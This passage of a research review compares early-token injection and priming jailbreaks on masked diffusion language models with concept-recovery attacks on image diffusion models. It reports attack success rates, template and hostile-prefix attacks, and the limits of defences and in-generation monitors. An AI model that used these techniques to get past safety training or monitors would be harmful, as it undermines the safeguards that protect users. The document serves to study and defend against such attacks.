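The main distinction is between tokens the model has predicted and tokens the sampler has committed. An agreeing word predicted at step 1 may disappear at step 2 because the sampler re-masked it, which is the kind of correction that He and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues found that refusals also often appeared and then vanished in runs that ended badly. Re-masking can therefore remove either kind of word, though in a model with good safety training the refusal usually remains.

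Injection skips this competition by committing the token immediately. The model can still write a refusal around that token. In Yamabe and Sakuma's test, LLaDA gave a safe answer about four times out of five after an injection at step 1. Path dependence is therefore a strong tendency, but one early token does not decide the answer by itself.

He and colleagues' formula gives a rough comparison of the two effects. If an injected token at step 1 temporarily made an unsafe answer certain, and 17.3% of the final answers were unsafe, the average factor over the remaining 127 steps would be about 0.986. For the injection at step 16, which led to 88.7% unsafe answers, it would be about 0.999, so the later steps corrected almost nothing. These factors are only illustrative because the two studies measured safety differently, but they suggest that the correction weakens as more harmful tokens are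 committed, though Recovery Alignment strengthens it again.

A refusal in the text may not show that the model has fully recovered, and Rahimi and colleagues also report harmful answers in which the model's internal state had moved partway back towards refusal without any sign of this in the text. They used this signal to build a detector that works during generation and needs less than a hundredth of the computation of existing defences. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues train simple classifiers on LLaDA's internal state even earlier, while the whole answer is still masked. A check at that point could catch a hostile prompt before the model commits to any words, but it would miss a token injected afterwards.

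## How far the language-model findings carry over to images

The priming results come from models that write text. Some of the findings carry over to image generators, which also build their output over many denoising steps, but others depend on features of text generation that most image generators lack.

### The two pipelines side by side

| Stage | Masked diffusion language model | Image diffusion model |
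|---|---|---|
| Where the prompt enters | As tokens in the same sequence as the answer | As embeddings that the network attends to, usually with guidance amplifying their effect |
| Intermediate state | Some finished words and some blanks | A latent in which every value mixes picture and noise |
| Whether a step can be undone | Usually not, unless a defence masks the words again | Yes, because every step recalculates every value |
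| Where a refusal comes from | The model writes it in place of the harmful answer | A separate check, since the generator always draws something |
| What an outside filter can read partway through | Finished words with gaps between them | A rough clean estimate, or the network's activations |
| Who can alter the state | White-box users, and anyone who can submit text with gaps to fill | White-box users, and to some extent anyone who can upload a picture |

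The most important difference is where refusals come from. A safety-trained language model can respond to a harmful request by writing a refusal, and the words of that refusal and those of a harmful answer are alternatives for the same positions in the text. Injecting an agreeing word makes a refusal less likely because it no longer fits well with the text before it. Most image generators produce an image for any prompt and cannot output a refusal, so safety depends on concept erasure, guidance or a check outside the model.

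Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, found the same difference inside commercial systems that produce both text and images. When GPT-5 turned down a text task, the model usually wrote the refusal itself. When GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 turned down an image task, the refusal always came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request. Image output was also less safe. GPT-5 gave unsafe results in 26.4% of text-to-image tests and 6.2% of text-to-text tests, while Gemini 2.5 did so in 44.0% and 36.4%. (Newer models have since replaced both.)

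Altering the state does not always require white-box access. Yusuf and colleagues point out that a diffusion language model can take prompt text at any position, including after the blanks. The template attack described earlier surrounds the blanks with harmful text, so it needs only an interface that accepts text with gaps.

The closest equivalent for images is inpainting, where the user supplies part of a picture and the model fills in the rest. Lu and colleagues hid part of a picture of an erased concept and had each edited model complete it. An image classifier recognised the object in 62 to 69% of the results, compared with 78% for the unedited model. These rates are weak evidence, because the classifier also saw the part of the picture that the researchers supplied.

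A better measure is the CLIP score between the filled region alone and the concept's name, which was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector and 22.7 for STEREO. Task Vector had resisted attempts to recover the concept by optimising the prompt, but it still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. A hosted editing tool could give users this kind of access, though its operator could screen the uploaded picture.

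A partly written answer may be no easier to check than a noisy latent, even though it contains real words. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) scored the harmfulness of LLaDA's internal representation of each token in the first part of the answer. The signal was weak in the early steps and strong only in later ones, so their detector runs only after the model has finished its first block of 32 tokens.

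### Early content shapes the result

There is good evidence that early steps strongly influence the output in image models too. In prompt-switching tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, the effect of the early prompt persisted in 19 to 50% of images after the prompt changed. Yang and colleagues found that the text's influence peaked within three steps. The early steps do not decide everything, though, since Sammani and colleagues could still add an accessory about halfway through a run.

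In text diffusion models, disrupting generation midway can do more damage than disrupting it at the start. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) gave LLaDA's base model short Wikipedia passages with 40% of the tokens masked. Lu re-masked 20% of the tokens at different points in the 32-step runs, let the model continue, and measured how much accuracy it lost in restoring the original passage. The loss was about one percentage point when the re-masking came at the start and about 11 points when it came between steps 15 and 18.

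The location of the errors suggests that the early steps matter more than the middle ones, even though the total loss peaked in the middle. After re-masking at step 2, the loss was 3.13 points, of which 2.96 were outside the re-masked positions. At the peak, nearly all of the loss (10.92 of 10.96 points) was at the re-masked positions. Early disturbances spread through the passage, while later ones stayed mostly local. Images show a similar pattern, since an early change can alter the whole composition and a late one may affect only a detail. The passages had only 10 to 25 tokens, so the pattern might differ in long answers.

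### Safety training misses contaminated states

Evidence from images also supports this claim well, at least for several common erasure methods. Ordinary safety training includes few answers that already contain harmful words. Similarly, methods such as ESD train an image model on fewer and fewer latents that contain the concept as the erasure takes effect. The inverted latents in Weng and colleagues' benchmark and the half-finished pictures in diffusion completion both expose this gap in training.

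The next table shows the priming results from Yamabe and Sakuma alongside the diffusion-completion results. Both tests require white-box access. The ranges cover seven erasure methods.

| | Priming | Diffusion completion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaDA Instruct | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Content | 100 harmful requests | Ten objects, such as a church |
| Guard | Training to refuse | Edits to the weights |
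| Rate with no interference | 2.0% | 0.0–4.4% |
| Rate after an early change | 21% in the main test, 17.3% averaged over three runs (step 1 of 128) | 1.1–42.7% (after 5 of 50 steps) |
| Rate after a later change | 88.7% (step 16 of 128) | 3.2–62.1% (after 10 of 50 steps) |
| What counts as a success | GPT-4o rates the answer harmful | A classifier names the erased object |

The table doesn't show whether text or images are easier to attack. Five steps of 50 and 16 steps of 128 are similar shares of a run, but their effects on the output are very different. By step 16, the attacker has fixed an eighth of the final answer word for word. After five steps of image generation, the picture accounts for less than 2% of the latent's variance, though that small contribution covers the whole picture.

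The judges differ too. GPT-4o rates the attacker's injected words as part of the answer, whereas in diffusion completion the edited model has to turn the early trace into a recognisable object. The choice of judge can also greatly change the success rate for the same answers, as Yamabe and Sakuma found with three scoring methods.

In the image test, the unedited model drew a recognisable object only 78.0% of the time, so UCE's 42.7% is 55% of the possible maximum. LLaDA has no equivalent figure from a version without safety training. The completion test measures whether an edit works, but because drawing a church is harmless, it doesn't measure whether a harmful image would reach a user.

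A fair test compares each guarded model with the same model without interference. In both studies, this comparison showed that guards that looked almost perfect from a clean start often failed from a contaminated one.

Gradient ascent and Task Vector are exceptions, with rates of 3.2% and 6.1% after ten unedited steps. Gradient ascent makes pictures of the concept less likely, while Task Vector first trains the model to draw the concept and then reverses that change. In ordinary diffusion training, both methods would train the network on noised pictures of the concept, which are contaminated states, and this may explain their resistance. However, both methods also made the model much worse at drawing other things, so some of the resistance may come from general damage.

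### Whether a tiny injection is enough

There is little image evidence for this claim. One token is less than 1% of LLaDA's answer, while diffusion completion replaces the entire latent. Han and Lee tested a small perturbation, but they applied it at least 15 steps into a 50-step run and switched to an unsafe prompt at the same time. In tests on one-step generators, optimising only the starting noise brought back some erased content. But those results are average classifier scores, and a one-step generator has no later steps in which to recover.

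The two-class example suggests that a small change could be enough. A shift of 0.8 changed the class on average, and the starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a length of about 128, so the shift is about 0.6% of that length. The shift has to be in the right direction, because one of the same size in a random direction would typically move the latent only about 0.006 along the line between the two classes.

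A person can recognise a word of agreement without knowing anything about the model, but a tiny change to a latent has its intended effect only in a particular network. Finding that change would normally require white-box access. A convincing test of whether the language-model findings carry over to images would keep the prompt fixed, vary only the size of the early change, and compare it with random changes of the same size. No published study appears to have done this.

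### Whether early content can be revised

In language models, the sampler usually leaves tokens fixed once it commits them. Lee, Han and Kim tracked risky tokens under that rule, meaning tokens whose internal representation looked more harmful than normal text when they were committed. In successful attacks, 80% of these tokens still looked risky after 32 steps and 72% after 96 steps, compared with 64% and 60% in failed attacks. So even when the model reached a safe answer, it usually hadn't neutralised the risky tokens.

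Their defence breaks the rule by masking the first block again, along with 80% of the prompt, if a small classifier flags that block. The model then rewrites the block while the defence steers its activations towards safety. On LLaDA, this cut the success rate of a hostile-prefix attack from 32.7% to 0.7%, but the template attack's success rate fell only from 85.5% to 63.4%. On Dream, the defence did not reduce the template attack's success rate (35.8% before, 36.0% after).

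Masking words again can also make attacks more successful. In the same tests, DiffuGuard lowered the average attack success rate on LLaDA from 41.4% to 33.5% but raised it on Dream from 18.5% to 42.2%. The Dream result is much worse than the average reduction DiffuGuard's developers reported across four models would suggest.

Evidence from image models weakens the claim. A diffusion image generator never locks any part of the latent in place, so a defender has no locking rule to break. Han and Lee's controller can correct the image repeatedly, and each correction affects every later step. IRECE, which replaces part of the latent with fresh noise, is the closest image equivalent of masking words again.

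An image diffusion model can revise early content, but it may not do so. At each step, the network receives the result of its earlier steps and tends to continue it, which is why the early prompt often persisted in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests.

#### Moving a defence from images to text

Yusuf and colleagues had to deal with this difference when they adapted their Safety-Aware Denoiser from an image method. The image version compares the current latent with a set of unsafe pictures. Because the noise is Gaussian, even a poor match gets some weight. For text, the exact formula gives each unsafe reference text the weight

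α^(number of matching words) · (1 − α)^(number of masked positions)

where α is the share of words that should be visible at that step. If even one committed word disagrees with the reference, the weight is zero. The model writes its own text, so after a few steps no reference would match and the guidance would have nothing to work with. Yusuf and colleagues therefore gave mismatches a small weight.

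Another difference is that the defence made the language model refuse less often, a side effect that guidance in an image generator cannot have because the generator writes no refusals. On direct harmful requests, the defence reduced LLaDA Instruct's refusals from 87.4% to 6.6%, while harmful answers barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. Most answers were apparently harmless but not recognisable as refusals, although Yusuf and colleagues warn that the automatic judges may be sensitive to style.

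### Training on contaminated states

Recovery Alignment trained LLaDA on partly harmful answers so that it learned to recover from them. The closest image result comes from *VisualErase* (2026), which trains the model on how the image develops during denoising instead of only changing what a word refers to. The method builds pairs of training examples, derives a denoising target from each pair, and applies that target to the model's predictions both with and without a prompt. It also trains the model to keep its general abilities. In tests on artistic styles, celebrities and nudity, seven attacks recovered little or none of the erased content.

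Training the unprompted prediction could be especially useful against steered noise. In Weng and colleagues' benchmark, edited models failed most often when the prompt was empty, because there was no text to trigger the erasure. *VisualErase* would still apply in that case.

The noise-aware unlearning of Komaei Koma and colleagues gives further support, since training on the starting noise that still failed removed many of the remaining failures. In their side-by-side examples with the same prompt and seed, the repaired model removed only the concept and kept the original picture's layout. This suggests that an image model can recover without discarding everything settled in the early steps, though the evidence is a selection of pictures rather than a measurement.

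The image evidence supports the claim, but it does not yet match the language-model test. In that test, Yamabe and Sakuma varied the amount of contamination and compared their method with the same training from clean starts. An equivalent image study would train on latents that already hold the concept, then test handovers after different numbers of steps. It would also need to define a good recovery, since a language model can refuse but an image model has to produce a safe picture that fits the composition already in place.

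### What the critical-window theory predicts

The theorem described earlier applies to both kinds of model, and Li, Karan and Chen use it to explain some jailbreaks. They imagine a language model that writes from left to right and has two modes, safe and harmful. In the safe mode, every answer opens with some form of refusal. Safe and harmful answers have almost no k-token openings in common, so the critical window covers the first k tokens. If someone keeps a harmful opening and lets the model write the rest, it will almost certainly stay in the harmful mode.

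Bayes' rule shows how this works:

odds of harmful mode = (share harmful · P(opening | harmful)) / (share safe · P(opening | safe))

Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and a certain opening appears in half of the harmful answers and 0.1% of the safe ones. Harmful answers with that opening then make up 1% of all answers, and safe answers with it make up 0.098%. If someone supplies the opening, the chance of a harmful answer rises from 2% to about 91%.

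Li, Karan and Chen argue that fine-tuning on corrections can reduce this effect. If the model learns from answers that start badly and then recover, bad openings become more common among safe answers. Raising their frequency among safe answers from 0.1% to 5% would cut the chance that a bad opening leads to a harmful answer to 17%, even if the overall share of harmful answers stayed the same. Recovery Alignment applies much the same idea to masked diffusion.

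#### What text and images have in common

The theory also covers masked diffusion directly. Suppose a model can write only two answers, equally often, and they differ in d positions. If each position is masked with probability t, the chance that at least one of the differing positions is visible is

1 − t^d

A single unmasked position where the possible answers differ is enough to identify the answer. If the answers differ in 100 positions, the chance that at least one of these is unmasked reaches 99.75% when 94% of the text is still masked. If they differ in only five, the chance reaches 99.75% only when 30% of the text is still masked.

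The two-class image example works similarly, with the distance between the pictures in place of the number of differing words. In both systems, large differences are decided early, while small ones can remain undecided much longer. In the idealised text model, one word is enough to determine the outcome, whereas in an image the evidence is spread thinly over the whole latent and grows as the noise falls. Real language models are less extreme than the idealised one, since LLaDA still gave a safe answer about four times out of five after an injection at step 1.

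Safe and unsafe images may separate later in generation than safe and harmful text. A refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first words, but a safe and an unsafe picture can share the same person, pose and background and differ only in clothing. Yamamoto and colleagues found that clothing became readable later than layout. Later separation could help explain why Han and Lee's attacks halfway through the run were at least as effective as their earlier ones.

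#### What the theory leaves out

The theorem describes what a model will produce from a given noise level. It doesn't model safety filters, but it does imply that a monitor that runs during generation and sees only the latent can't reliably tell safe from unsafe outputs at a step where their noised versions overlap almost completely. Even when those versions are well separated, a real classifier might not have learned the difference. The theory also describes only typical noisy states, and an attacker can use atypical ones.

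It doesn't predict whether a prompt filter will notice a request or a final-image checker will miss a picture. Li, Karan and Chen did test a related method for detecting harmful prompts to language models, which compares a response's likelihood in the harmful mode with its overall likelihood. On five types of jailbreak, the share of harmful prompts it caught was 5 to 10 times its false-positive rate, so at a false-positive rate of 1% it would catch only 5 to 10% of them.

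### Image generators that fill in masked tokens

Some image generators work much more like LLaDA. They represent a picture as a grid of tokens, each chosen from a fixed set of visual codes, and fill in the masked positions over several steps. Show-o does this for images but generates text from left to right. MMaDA uses masked diffusion for both images and text.

Masked-token image generators could separate the effects of two differences between the pipelines. They can commit a token and leave it in place, as LLaDA can, but like Stable Diffusion, they have no obvious way to write a refusal into a picture. If early injection were very effective in these models, commitment alone would probably be enough to cause the weakness. If it had little effect, the competition with a refusal might be essential to the language-model result, although the cause could also be that an image token usually describes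 only a small patch and may carry less meaning than a word.

Existing safety tests do not show how far the language-model findings carry over to images. *UniSAFE* tested 15 models with 6,802 requests, some of which included images. The table gives the share of unsafe output for a few of the models.

| Model | How it makes images | Text-to-image | Text-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | Fills in masked tokens | 60.6% | 15.5% |
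| Show-o2 | Denoises a latent | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Janus-Pro | Writes image tokens in sequence | 64.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen-Image | Denoises a latent | 73.1% | – |

The image rates are fairly close, so filling in masked tokens does not seem to make ordinary requests much safer or more dangerous. Show-o's low text rate may not reflect good safety training. The model scored only 27% on a general test of multimodal understanding, and a weak model may fail to carry out a harmful request even if it does not refuse. Lee, Cho and colleagues also note that Show-o and Show-o2 started from different language models, which may explain part of the gap between their text results.

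Leng and colleagues tested Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U using only prompts, with external filters off. *UniSAFE* gives no results for MMaDA, and Yamabe and Sakuma tested only MMaDA's text generation. No published test appears to have injected content into the early image tokens of MMaDA or any other masked-token generator.

The same features could affect defences. *Obliviate* (2026) adapted ESD to models that generate image tokens in sequence, but applying it directly damaged the pictures before it removed the concept. ESD compares a model's predictions with and without the prompt. In a diffusion model, both predictions start from the same noisy latent, but in the direct sequential version, each followed a different partial picture. Using the same partial picture for both predictions made training stable, and updating the model over whole sequences made the erasure fast.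 A masked-token generator could use the same partly filled grid for both predictions, which might avoid the original problem.

Without further safety training, MMaDA would be a poor first choice for an injection test because it already answers most harmful text requests. A masked-token generator with working concept erasure would give a clearer result.
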